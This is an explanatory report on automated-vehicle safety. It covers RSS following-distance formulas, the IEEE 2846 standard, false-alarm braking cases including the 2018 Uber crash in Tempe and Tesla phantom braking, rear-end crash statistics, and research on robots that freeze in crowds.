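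Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, the front car can brake at only 4 m/s² and the rear car at 8 m/s², and the response time and acceleration are the same as before. The original RSS formula gives a minimum gap of 1.25 metres. But the gap shrinks by 3 metres during the one-second response time and by another 4.5 metres before the speeds match, so the true minimum is 7.5 metres. The formula can therefore give a gap that is too short as well as one that is too long. Koopman and colleagues added a term to cover cases like this one.

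For the wider problem, they proposed dividing the conditions a car is built for into many small sets, such as flat dry motorway or hilly road with ice. Engineers can then prove safety within each set using that set's own worst case. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has picked the right set, which it can judge from evidence such as temperature, maps and recent rain. The method also applies beyond braking. For example, a planner could slow sharply when a ball rolls into the street, without assuming that a child is about to run out from behind every parked car, which would keep traffic from ever moving.

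*VLM-CASE* (2026) draws on earlier calibration studies to argue that values fitted to average human driving can be too lax in bad conditions and too strict in good ones. It also argues that existing adaptive methods have no source of knowledge about the surroundings while the car is driving, and proposes using a vision-language model, an AI system that interprets images and text, to supply it. A car could then keep shorter gaps on dry roads and longer ones in rain. But the safety proof would depend on the model reading the scene correctly, much as the proof in the 2019 proposal depended on choosing the right set of conditions.

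### When a driver moves into the gap

A long gap also leaves room for other cars to cut in. If a car 4.5 metres long pulls into the middle of the 56.5-metre gap at the same speed as the traffic, the RSS car is then 26 metres behind it, less than half the minimum. The other driver is responsible if the cut-in was reckless, but the RSS car must still avoid a crash if it can and gradually return to a safe distance.

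If the car brakes at 4 m/s², it must brake for a little over a second, slowing from 20 to about 15 metres per second, before the gap is safe under the formula. RSS also allows a gentler recovery, provided the cars do not collide and the danger ends within the planning period. Once the full gap is restored, the car is about 30 metres, or 1.5 seconds, behind where it would have been. Ten such cut-ins would delay it by only 15 seconds, so the repeated slowing probably bothers passengers and the drivers behind more than the delay does.

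There is evidence that RSS helps after a cut-in. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration and evaluation of responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) in automated vehicle performance*, took 200 cut-ins from recordings of everyday driving in Shanghai in which the time to collision fell below 3 seconds. In a simulator, they replaced the driver behind with adaptive cruise control, either alone or combined with RSS. With RSS, the average time to collision was 2.86 seconds longer than with the human drivers and 0.94 seconds longer than with cruise control alone, so cruise control accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement over human drivers.

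The study took each cut-in as given, so it did not measure how many more drivers would cut in front of a car that leaves more room.

### Tests against human driving

In ordinary traffic, the main complaint about RSS is that its following distances are too long. Chai, Zeng and colleagues (2020) report that these considerable distances make traffic less efficient. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates dangerous test scenes for self-driving cars, notes that the formula can require more room than is needed in a near miss. This is because it allows for the car behind to keep accelerating throughout the response time, and then assumes it brakes only weakly.

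*Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety* (Hassanin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) modifies the formula to shorten the gap without losing the benefit. It replaces the maximum acceleration with whatever positive acceleration the car had a moment earlier, and adds a small gap for standing still. For a car at a steady speed, the first change alone would cut our 56.5 metres to 45.

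They tested both versions in simulation on 6,146 stretches of car-following from Shanghai, 223 of which were near-crashes. The modified version drove faster on average, accelerated more comfortably and left shorter gaps. RSS made at least 80% of the near-crashes less severe. With one of the two controllers they tried, the average minimum time to collision rose from 1.65 to 4.08 seconds in most of these events. The change initially made acceleration less stable, so the researchers had to adjust the controllers.

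Intel had considered a similar idea, dropping the acceleration term when the car does not intend to speed up, but decided against it because the checker would need information about every unintended acceleration, such as rolling down a slope. The Shanghai version uses measured acceleration rather than intentions, so it would detect the acceleration caused by a slope. But the original proof no longer covers this version, because a car that was just cruising can still speed up during the response time. The Shanghai results suggest that losing the proof may matter little in practice, though 223 near-crashes are too few to show how the car would perform in very rare events.

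*RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* (2021) describes a method for fitting the parameters that relies mostly on data from ordinary driving, so it does not require many crashes, and evaluates it on recordings from Los Angeles. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to driving functions that do not run on the car's own computer. Any delay in the connection would presumably add to the response time, and in our first example each extra tenth of a second lengthens the gap by 3.3 metres.

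### A standard for reasonable assumptions

Mobileye's researchers had asked for an outside body to decide what a driver may assume. IEEE, an engineers' association that publishes technical standards, took up part of the task. Its standard 2846, published in April 2022, lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers must consider in their safety models, but it does not prescribe RSS or any other model.

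In slides from shortly before the standard's publication, IEEE (2022) defined "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The standard covers common scenes, such as following another road user, meeting oncoming traffic or approaching a junction with a blocked view, and lists the quantities a developer has to bound in each. When a car follows another, for example, the developer must assume a maximum braking rate for the car in front. The slides give that maximum as a symbol, without a number.

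The working group knew of only two regulations that came close to setting a value for *B*. A German regulation lets a car assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². A UN regulation on automated lane keeping treats braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, although it refers to the car's own braking. The gap in our first example is 61.5 metres with the German figure and would be 41.5 metres with 5 m/s².

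The range is wider still for pedestrians. A review that the group compiled from 30 documents includes average speeds of 1.5 to 1.9 metres per second at crossings and a maximum of 12.4 metres per second for someone running across a junction, which is about the top speed of a world-record sprinter. In two seconds, a pedestrian covers 3 to 4 metres at the average speeds and almost 25 metres at the maximum. A planner that allowed for the maximum speed at every kerb would rarely let the car drive past a pedestrian.

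Later work has concentrated on how to find values for these assumptions. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) used the standard's method to derive numerical bounds on road users' behaviour from real data. IEEE's recommended practice 3321 (2024) covers how to choose values for a given scene, update them as the scene changes and validate the choice. IEEE also approved an amendment to the standard in 2025, which its working-group page lists as pending publication.

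The amended standard still does not cover errors in perception and prediction, and IEEE states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. A car can therefore make every assumption the standard requires, keep the right distance, and still brake hard for something its sensors wrongly detect as a car.

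## Braking for objects that prove harmless

A false alarm occurs when a car brakes for or steers around something that posed no danger. Plastic bags, steam, shadows and overhanging branches can trigger one, because the planner often has to act before the software can identify the object. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 50 metres to stop. At that distance, a bag 30 centimetres wide spans about a third of a degree of a camera's view.

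The sensors also don't measure everything that determines whether an object is dangerous. Lidar measures a bag's shape and position but not its weight, and the droplets in steam can reflect laser light as a solid surface does. A camera records a shadow as a dark patch, so the software has to infer whether the patch has any height. An overhanging branch may be in the car's path, but brushing its leaves would do little harm.

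### The threshold for braking

Suppose the planner estimates a probability *p* that the object ahead is dangerous. Let C_false be the cost of stopping for a harmless object and C_hit the cost of hitting a dangerous one. For simplicity, assume that braking always prevents the collision and that a necessary stop costs nothing. Braking then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_false, and driving on has an expected cost of *p* × C_hit. Braking is the cheaper choice when

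*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_hit).

If hitting a harmful object is 1,000 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the planner should brake whenever the chance that an object is harmful exceeds 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. It should therefore brake even for an object that is 99.8% likely to be harmless.

The harm from a needless stop depends on the road. Suppose a needless stop on an empty street has a harm score of 1 and a hit has a score of 1,000. On a motorway with a lorry close behind, a sudden stop might also carry a one-in-ten chance of a rear-end crash with a score of 500. This raises the expected harm of a needless stop to 51 and the probability threshold for braking to about 5%. A planner with the same threshold everywhere would brake too readily on the motorway or too reluctantly in the street.

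### Why most alarms are false

Dangerous objects are rare, so even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a fleet of cars passes a million objects, of which 100 are dangerous. If the software brakes for 99% of the dangerous objects and 1% of the harmless ones, it brakes for 99 dangerous objects and 9,999 harmless ones. Only about one in a hundred of these braking events was needed.

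If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the cars are still right to brake every time the detector reports a danger. A 1% chance of danger is ten times the threshold for braking, and the 9,999 needless stops do far less harm than the 99 collisions that braking could prevent. But passengers would find such a car unbearable. If it passed 100 objects per kilometre, it would brake needlessly about once every kilometre. Designers therefore have a strong reason to make the car less sensitive, but unless they also improve the detector, the car will miss more of the real dangers.

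### Reducing the conflict

Better classification helps on both counts. One approach is to brake only when two sensors agree that an object is dangerous. If each has the error rates above and their errors are independent, both will raise a false alarm for only one harmless object in 10,000, and about half of all stops will be necessary. The cars would miss two dangerous objects per million instead of one, but the weighted total of misses and needless stops would fall from about 11,000 to about 2,100. This gain depends on the errors being independent, and two cameras looking at the same shadow may well make the same mistake.

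The car can also slow gently while it gathers evidence. A car travelling at 13 metres per second with an unidentified object 40 metres ahead can keep its speed for two seconds, then brake hard at 7 m/s² and stop with 2 metres to spare. If it instead slows at a mild 1.5 m/s² during those two seconds, it reaches 10 metres per second and can then brake hard and stop with 10 metres to spare. That gives the software roughly another second to identify the object. If the object is harmless, the car speeds up again and has lost about half a second. Because gentle slowing disrupts the ride so little, the planner can use it at probabilities far too low to justify a hard stop. Gentle slowing doesn't help when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van a few metres away.

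A planner that estimates both the probability and the harm of contact can avoid some stops without identifying the object. Suppose a needless stop has a harm of 1, and a low shape on the road is probably a bag, which is harmless to hit. There is a 5% chance that it is a cardboard box, with a harm of 5, and a 0.1% chance that it is a crouching child, with a harm of 10,000. Driving on has an expected harm of 10.25, nearly all of it from the chance of hitting a child, so the car should stop. If a closer look cuts the chance of a child to one in a million, the expected harm drops to 0.26 and the car should drive on, although the software still can't distinguish a bag from a box.

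### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows what a measure against false alarms can do when the hazard is real.

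The car, a modified Volvo with one human operator, was travelling at about 44 mph, or 20 metres per second. Its radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away. Braking at 4 m/s² would have stopped it in half that distance. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian, because it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier movement and had to forecast her path without it.

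| Seconds before impact | Classification | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
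| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

At 1.5 seconds the planner chose a path around her. At 1.2 seconds that path no longer worked, and the software registered an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or jerk above 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the system began "action suppression", Uber's term for withholding braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while the system checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when that second began. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

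After the delay, the system would brake up to its limits if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and begin to slow gradually. It was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. In Tempe, the delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact, the alert sounded, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The car was about 22 metres from her when the delay began, calculated from the NTSB's speed figures. Braking at 7 m/s² from that moment would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph, ignoring the time brakes take to build up force. With jerk limited to 5 m/s³, the impact speed would have been about 35 mph. The European Commission sets the same jerk limit for standing passengers, but makes an exception for emergencies.

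Taking a second to check for a false alarm adds little risk when the object is 100 metres away. Uber's system made this check just before impact, when the car was covering nearly 2 metres every tenth of a second. The car had not slowed for the pedestrian in the preceding four seconds. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, every forecast kept her out of its path, and when one put her partly in its lane, the planner generated a path around her.

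Streetsblog's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) cites a report, based on two anonymous sources at Uber, that the company had made its emergency braking less sensitive to unidentified objects. It also cites a journalist's account that Uber was rushing to offer paid rides in Arizona by the end of that year. The NTSB's findings confirm that Uber was worried about false alarms, but the link to the deadline comes from press reports.

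The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She had been looking down towards her phone for five of the last six seconds, and an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The investigators also blamed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks and its weak supervision of operators. They found that Uber had increased the danger by designing its software not to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable, and by switching off Volvo's own emergency braking without fully replacing it. Uber later made Volvo's system available during automated driving. It also changed its own software to allow braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changed.

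### Sudden braking in Teslas

The best-documented complaints about needless braking, or "phantom braking", concern Tesla's driver assistance. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation in February 2022. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) reports 354 complaints from a population of an estimated 416,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. By the end, the investigation covered 695,000 cars and about 25,900 incidents, mostly from Tesla's records.

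NHTSA's closing summary, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), describes a typical complaint in which a car on a fast road lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, although the driver saw no vehicle ahead in the lane. Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars neither stopped completely nor left their lanes. Some of Tesla's data fitted a change in mid-2021, when the company switched from combining radar with cameras to using cameras alone. That is consistent with software mistaking shadows for obstacles, but NHTSA did not establish it as the cause.

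Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reported on 2 July that NHTSA had closed the investigation on 29 June without requiring any action from Tesla. The regulator had identified no collisions and judged the demonstrated hazard low. It also said that reports had fallen after two software updates in early 2022, to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Complaints are a rough guide to how often cars brake needlessly, since they also rose when the subject was in the news. NHTSA added that closing the case did not mean it had concluded that no safety defect exists.

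The absence of collisions is plausible given the speeds. Suppose a car at 65 mph loses 15 mph over two seconds. A driver two seconds behind starts with a gap of 58 metres and, even without braking, loses only about 7 metres by the time the car ahead stops slowing. A driver half a second behind starts with under 15 metres and, without braking, would hit the car a little over a second after it stops slowing. So a brief false alarm is mainly dangerous to tailgaters, while a complete stop on a fast road endangers everyone who comes up behind.

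### Two deaths in stopped Teslas

In August 2026, the news site Electrek linked two fatal crashes from October 2025 to Teslas that had stopped in live freeway lanes with driver assistance engaged. *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* describes the first, on 6 October in Florida. A lorry clipped a Model 3 standing in the centre lane of Interstate 4 and pushed it into a second lorry, killing the Tesla's 43-year-old driver. *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* (Lambert, 2026) describes the second, on 31 October in Mesa, Arizona. Just after 3 a.m., a pickup truck hit the back of a stationary Model 3 on a freeway, and the Tesla's driver died at the scene.

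Electrek matched these crashes to reports Tesla filed with NHTSA, using details such as the place, time and model. For both cars, Tesla reported a speed of 0 mph before the crash and listed the driver assistance as "Verified Engaged".

The public records do not show why either car stopped. Popa (2026) writes in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that Tesla blacked out the crash description and software version in both reports as confidential business information. Electrek considers phantom braking an obvious possible cause in the Florida case, but accepts that the driver may have had a medical emergency while the system held the car in place.

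NHTSA's investigation doesn't settle the matter. Both cars were 2020 models, which it did not cover. The complaints it collected described cars that slowed and carried on, so phantom braking is a weaker explanation for a complete stop. But those drivers had typically pressed the accelerator, which a driver who was asleep or ill could not have done. Tesla says it has data recorded by the cars, which could show whether the software braked, what it had detected and what the driver did.

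### Rear-end collisions with automated cars

If needless braking often causes crashes, other drivers should run into automated cars unusually often. A fair test of this needs the number of rear-end collisions per mile and a comparison with human drivers on similar roads. Raw counts are not enough, because a car that rarely hits anything will have a high share of crashes caused by others, however well it brakes. Smart Cities Dive reports that Uber's test cars had 37 crashes in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018 and were the striking vehicle in only two. These figures seem to fit frequent needless braking, but they could also mean that the cars rarely hit anything.

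Goodall (2021), in *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, compared how often other vehicles hit human drivers from behind with how often they hit automated cars tested in California between 2014 and early 2020. Because companies there had to report even the lightest contact, Goodall took his human baseline from a study that also captured minor bumps, using cameras and sensors to record more than 3,500 people's driving. He weighted the baseline by drivers' age. The test cars were hit from behind 17.2 times per million miles, compared with 3.6 times for human drivers.

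Much of that gap may come from where the companies tested. The human rate was 6.6 in urban areas and 7.6 in business and industrial areas. Waymo tested mainly in suburban Mountain View and had a rate of 10.4, with a margin of error that overlaps the one for humans in business and industrial areas. Cruise, then a robotaxi developer, had a rate of 43.6 in downtown San Francisco, where traffic may be denser than in any part of the human baseline.

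Goodall then separated moving cars from stopped ones:

| Hits from behind per million miles | Test cars | Human drivers, urban areas | Human drivers, business and industrial areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| While moving | 8.4 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| While stopped | 8.9 | 0.0 | 1.8 |

The difference was statistically significant for stopped cars but not for moving ones. Goodall concludes that if the test cars' behaviour contributed, where and when they stopped is a likelier reason than how sharply they braked. Needless stops could still be a cause, because a car that has already halted for a shadow counts as stopped. The test cars may also have stopped more often per mile because they obeyed every stop sign.

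Newer evidence on driverless cars is more favourable. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the insurer-funded US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways. The researchers read the crash reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars in 13 two-vehicle crashes, or 0.26 times per million miles, compared with 0.43 for human drivers.

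That is 40% lower, but with only 13 crashes the 95% confidence interval runs from 65% lower to 3% higher. Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, a statistically significant difference. The smaller reduction in being hit from behind could mean that the cars' stops surprise people, but it could equally be because a car has little control over the driver behind it.

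The two studies can both be right because they count different crashes. Teoh and colleagues judged 209 of the 262 front-to-rear crashes, across all the companies in the data, too minor to report to the police. If needless braking mostly causes minor crashes, Goodall's method would count them, but the method used by Teoh and colleagues would miss most of them. Neither study isolates the crashes in which an automated car braked for something harmless.

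Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed individual reports of 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and in which someone was hurt or an airbag went off. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Half of these happened while the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light, and 13 while it was moving. The reviewers found only a couple of cases of possible phantom braking. In one, the car had stopped for a "potential nearby emergency vehicle" that may not have existed. In another, it had started to move, then stopped and switched on its hazard lights for reasons not given in the report.

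The review has no human comparison group and relies on Waymo's descriptions, so it can't give a rate, but it suggests that false alarms cause a small share of the serious rear-end crashes. Stops in bad places may matter more. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, and it stopped in the right-hand lane just past the entrance ramp. It had reached the limit of where it could drive and had not mistaken anything for a hazard. Four vehicles got around it. After more than two minutes, an SUV tried to pass it and collided with a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

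## Freezing among people who would make room

A car can also get stuck even when its software has correctly identified everything around it. Suppose a car is waiting to turn into a side street outside a station, where people keep crossing. Most of them would let it through if it edged forward. But the planner finds that every path forward might cross somebody's future position, so the car waits for the crowd to thin out.

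Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, described the freezing robot problem. Once a scene becomes complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours. They were writing about small robots in crowds, and most later experiments have also used slow indoor robots, so the results only partly apply to cars.

### How forecasts fill the road

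Suppose a planner's forecast of a pedestrian's position has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres now, growing by 0.5 metres for every second it looks ahead. If the planner keeps two standard deviations clear, it excludes 2 × (0.3 + 0.5*t*) metres on each side of the pedestrian at *t* seconds ahead. That is 1.6 metres at one second and 3.6 metres at three, more than the width of a typical lane. At three seconds, the excluded zones around two people standing on opposite kerbs of a 7-metre street would cover the whole street.

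Better forecasts are the obvious remedy. If the uncertainty grew half as fast, the planner would exclude 2.1 metres on each side after three seconds, leaving a 2.8-metre gap between the two people, just wide enough for a car.

Trautman and Krause argue, however, that forecasts of individuals and their uncertainty have little to do with freezing. When three people, each half a metre wide, walk abreast and evenly spaced down a corridor 3 metres wide, the gaps between them and beside the walls are about 37 centimetres. A robot 60 centimetres wide coming towards them cannot fit through any of these gaps, even with a perfect forecast of where everyone will walk. But if the three moved to within 10 centimetres of each other and of one wall, they would leave 1.2 metres free on the other side. People make room for each other like this all the time, but the forecast only describes how they would walk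 if the robot were not there.

### Predicting first or planning jointly

A predict-then-plan system forecasts what everyone else will do and then fits its own path around the forecast. In Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, a doctoral thesis, such a planner chooses the robot's path *r* to minimise

expected cost = ∫ *c*(*r*, *h*) *p*(*h* | *z*) d*h*

where *h* stands for the paths of all the people, *z* for the observations so far, and *c* for the length of the robot's path plus penalties for collisions. The robot's path does not appear in the forecast *p*(*h* | *z*), so no choice of *r* can change where the planner expects people to be.

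With perfect prediction, the forecast puts all its weight on one set of paths, *h*\*, and the expected cost becomes *c*(*r*, *h*\*). Each person added to a fixed area takes up free space, so the cost of even the best path keeps rising. Removing uncertainty therefore cannot prevent freezing in a dense enough crowd. Uncertainty raises the cost further by spreading each person's predicted position over a larger area. In a sparse crowd, it can block the road by itself, as in the street example, and Trautman accepts that better forecasts help there.

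One alternative is to forecast how people will respond to each path the robot might take, *p*(*h* | *z*, *r*). Trautman warns that if the model assumes everyone will give way, the robot will act as if it controlled the crowd, which would make it obnoxious and possibly dangerous. His own method treats the robot as one more member of the crowd and forecasts all the paths together:

*p*(*r*, *h* | *z*) = (1/*Z*) × *ψ*(*r*, *h*) × *p*(*r* | *z*) × *p*(*h*₁ | *z*) × … × *p*(*h*ₙ | *z*).

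The last terms describe where the robot and each of the *n* people would go if no one else were there. *ψ* makes near-collisions improbable. It is the product of one factor for every pair at every moment, 1 − *α* exp(−*d*²/2*s*²), where *d* is the distance between the two, *s* sets the safety margin and *α* is between 0.9 and 0.99. The factor is close to 1 for a pair far apart and at most 0.1 for a pair in the same spot. *Z* scales the total probability to 1. The planner finds the most probable combination of paths, carries out the first step of the robot's path, and repeats the calculation with new observations.

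A simplified case shows the difference. A robot and a pedestrian are walking straight at each other and must be 1 metre apart when they pass. Suppose that each one's preferred sideways position follows a bell curve centred on the straight line, with a spread of *σ*ᵣ for the robot and *σ*ₕ for the pedestrian. Predict-then-plan keeps the pedestrian on the line, so the robot must move aside by the full metre. In the most probable joint solution, the robot moves aside by

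*σ*ᵣ² / (*σ*ᵣ² + *σ*ₕ²) metres

and the pedestrian moves the rest. With equal spreads, each moves half a metre. If a wall leaves the robot only 0.6 metres of room, the predict-then-plan robot freezes and the joint planner still has a path. But if the pedestrian then fails to move, the two will be only half a metre apart.

### Lunchtime in a cafeteria

Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested these planners in a Caltech cafeteria (*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, 2013). A wheeled robot had to travel 6 metres between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain, among customers whose movements were unscripted. The researchers collected 488 runs over about three months. An operator stopped the robot if it came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. The researchers counted these runs as unsafe.

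| Planner | Runs | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Predict-then-plan, several possible destinations per person | 126 | 63% |
| Joint, one destination per person | 89 | 28% |
| Joint, several possible destinations per person | 108 | 19% |

The joint planner with one destination per person modelled individuals more crudely than the predict-then-plan system, but its rate of unsafe runs was less than half as high. This is good evidence that modelling people's reactions matters more than forecasting each person well.

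At moderate densities, the better joint planner was much safer than predict-then-plan. Predict-then-plan was unsafe in more than half of its runs at 0.3 people per square metre and above, and in more than 80% at 0.55 and above. The better joint planner was unsafe in less than 30% of its runs at densities up to 0.65. Above 0.8, where customers stood almost shoulder to shoulder, both failed consistently.

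A fourth planner only adjusted its speed along a straight line and stopped whenever a collision was likely. It was always safe, but above 0.55 people per square metre it stopped moving forward entirely. The predict-then-plan robot froze less obviously. It predicted no free space in the crowd, so it crept along the walls, and its steering was too imprecise to avoid hitting them. *CoopUQ* (2026), which describes 48 real-world trials with robots among one to three pedestrians, notes that a robot may still hit a wall when people surround it.

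Six people also drove the cafeteria robot by remote control, for 85 runs. Trautman and colleagues say their joint planner did about as well as these operators at densities near one person per square metre. The travel times support this claim better than the safety results do, since the operators never needed an emergency stop and the joint planner failed consistently in the densest crowds. The researchers also warn that an operator stayed within a few metres of the robot during every run, which probably affected how the crowd behaved.

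### Misjudging how far people will move

Freezing may be only the extreme case of a broader problem. Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2024), in *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch*, point out that robots' performance in earlier crowd experiments fell threefold as density rose from 0.2 to 0.55 people per square metre, although the robots did not stop until 0.55. They argue that the broader cause is misjudging people's willingness to share space, which they call flexibility, and especially assuming that it stays constant during an encounter. This can make a robot too cautious, as when a self-driving car creeps across an intersection, or too aggressive, as when a robot merges too quickly into a stream of pedestrians.

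In the head-on example, flexibility is the spread of the bell curve. If the pedestrian's spread is half the robot's, the joint solution is for the robot to move 0.8 metres and the pedestrian 0.2. If the planner wrongly assumes equal spreads, the robot moves only 0.5 metres and the two pass 0.7 metres apart. If the spreads are equal but the planner assumes the pedestrian's is half the robot's, the robot moves 0.8 metres when 0.5 would have been enough. Predict-then-plan is the limit at which the planner assumes the pedestrian has no flexibility.

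Sun and colleagues illustrate their argument with a robot and a pedestrian who approach a door from opposite sides, where the door is wide enough for both. A predict-then-plan robot predicts that the pedestrian will walk straight through the middle, so it dodges. A joint planner that measures the pedestrian's flexibility in open space and keeps that estimate fixed also does badly, because it predicts that the pedestrian will slow down and then dart through the gap, and it plans a similarly aggressive path for the robot.

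To fix this, Sun and colleagues plan how both bell curves will change. The planner keeps each curve as close as possible to what that party would prefer in open space, while limiting the overlap between them, ∫ *P*ᵣ(*x*) *P*ₕ(*x*) d*x*. In the doorway example, both curves narrow and shift as the two parties approach. The parties start adjusting farther from the door and pass through together. Sun and colleagues call this an "anecdotal case study". It shows what the planners compute but does not measure how real people behave at doors. They add that solving the problem fast enough for practical use remains difficult.

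*Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds* (2026) also tries to estimate how cooperative each pedestrian is, but uses the estimate to decide how far ahead the robot should plan. In the street example, planning one second ahead instead of three cuts the excluded space from 3.6 to 1.6 metres on each side, but gives less warning.

### When people do not make room

The main objection to joint planning is that people may not yield, so counting on them to do so is unsafe. *TASC* (2026), a paper on service robots, reports that real pedestrians do not reliably behave the way ORCA, a standard avoidance method, assumes, and that ORCA fails when they don't. Trautman and colleagues had tried a related method in the cafeteria and abandoned it, partly because the robot sometimes did not respond to a person walking directly at it.

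The strongest recent evidence for the objection comes from *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026). Eighty people in Michigan and Toulouse built block towers in pairs at tables around a space 3.5 metres square, while a robot drove between the tables. Each pair worked alongside five versions of the robot, which differed only in how they predicted people's movements.

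The researchers measured how much each party did to avoid an approaching collision. A positive score means moving out of the way, and a negative score means moving further toward the collision. In Michigan the robot averaged 0.03 and the people −0.04. In Toulouse the robot averaged 0.18 and the people 0.02. So people did much less than the robot to avoid collisions, and in Michigan they moved slightly toward them on average.

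The two cooperation-based predictors did not clearly beat simpler ones. The version that ignored people had higher team productivity than either of them, people moved most smoothly around it, and some found it more predictable. No version went faster than 0.3 metres per second, so this result does little to support cars that ignore pedestrians. One of the cooperation-based predictors, which had learned from recordings of pedestrians, caused less discomfort than the version that ignored people. The other, which assumed that people and robot would cooperate equally, caused more discomfort than predicting that people would stand still.

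These results do not refute the cafeteria study. With two people in about 12 square metres, the space was much emptier than the cafeteria at its busiest, and the participants were occupied with a task. People may also yield more to a robot they notice. The Toulouse robot weighed 227 kilograms and the Michigan one less than 25, although Stratton and colleagues cannot separate the effect of size from that of other differences between the sites. When the cafeteria was crowded, customers hardly noticed the first version of the robot, so the researchers gave it the bulk of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

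Trautman replies that observations override the assumption of cooperation. As the robot gets closer to someone who is not moving aside, the forecast shifts towards that person continuing ahead, and the robot goes around them. This works if the evidence comes early enough. The cafeteria robot could stop in half a second, but a car at 13 m/s braking at 4 m/s² needs more than three seconds and 21 metres to stop.

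Other researchers try to rely less on people yielding. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) identifies pedestrians walking into the robot's way, predicts where they will be shortly, and draws a boundary around those positions. The robot then turns by the smallest angle that avoids the whole zone. A car in a narrow street often has no room for such a detour. The researchers report over 80% less freezing than with earlier methods. Their method aims only to reduce freezing in moderately dense crowds, since avoiding it completely in denser ones is hard without cooperation.

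*HiCrowd* (2026) has the robot move with the flow of the crowd. In 20 trials in a busy science museum, where the robot often had to get past about 10 people, the researchers saw no significant collisions or freezing. However, the robot moved only while a human supervisor held its handle, and visitors may well have been making room for the supervisor.

A robot can also signal people to move. Nishimura and Yonetani (2020), in *L2B*, trained a simulated robot that could beep at pedestrians, penalizing it for crowding people or beeping too close to them. Among 20 simulated pedestrians, it reached its goal in 91% of runs, compared with 70% for a robot that could not beep, and collided half as often. Among 15, it almost never ran out of time, while the silent robot did so in 16% of runs. But the beeping robot collided in 12% of those runs, compared with 6% for the silent robot, even though the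 simulated pedestrians always responded to beeps.

### Keeping a way out

Contingency planning lets a car find out whether others will yield without depending on it. The planner prepares a separate continuation for each thing the others might do, but all the continuations begin with the same first step. In a simple form, it minimises

cost of the first step + Σ *p*ₖ × cost of continuation *k*

where *p*ₖ is the probability of response *k*, and every continuation must be safe if that response occurs.

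Suppose a merging car would have to wait 10 seconds for a clear gap. It could instead move towards the lane marking, which takes 1 second, and see whether the driver behind a smaller gap slows down. If the chance that the driver slows down is 60%, the expected delay is 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 5 seconds. Trying this saves time on average whenever that chance is above 10%. A planner that commits to the merge without a fallback would need the chance to be close to 100%.

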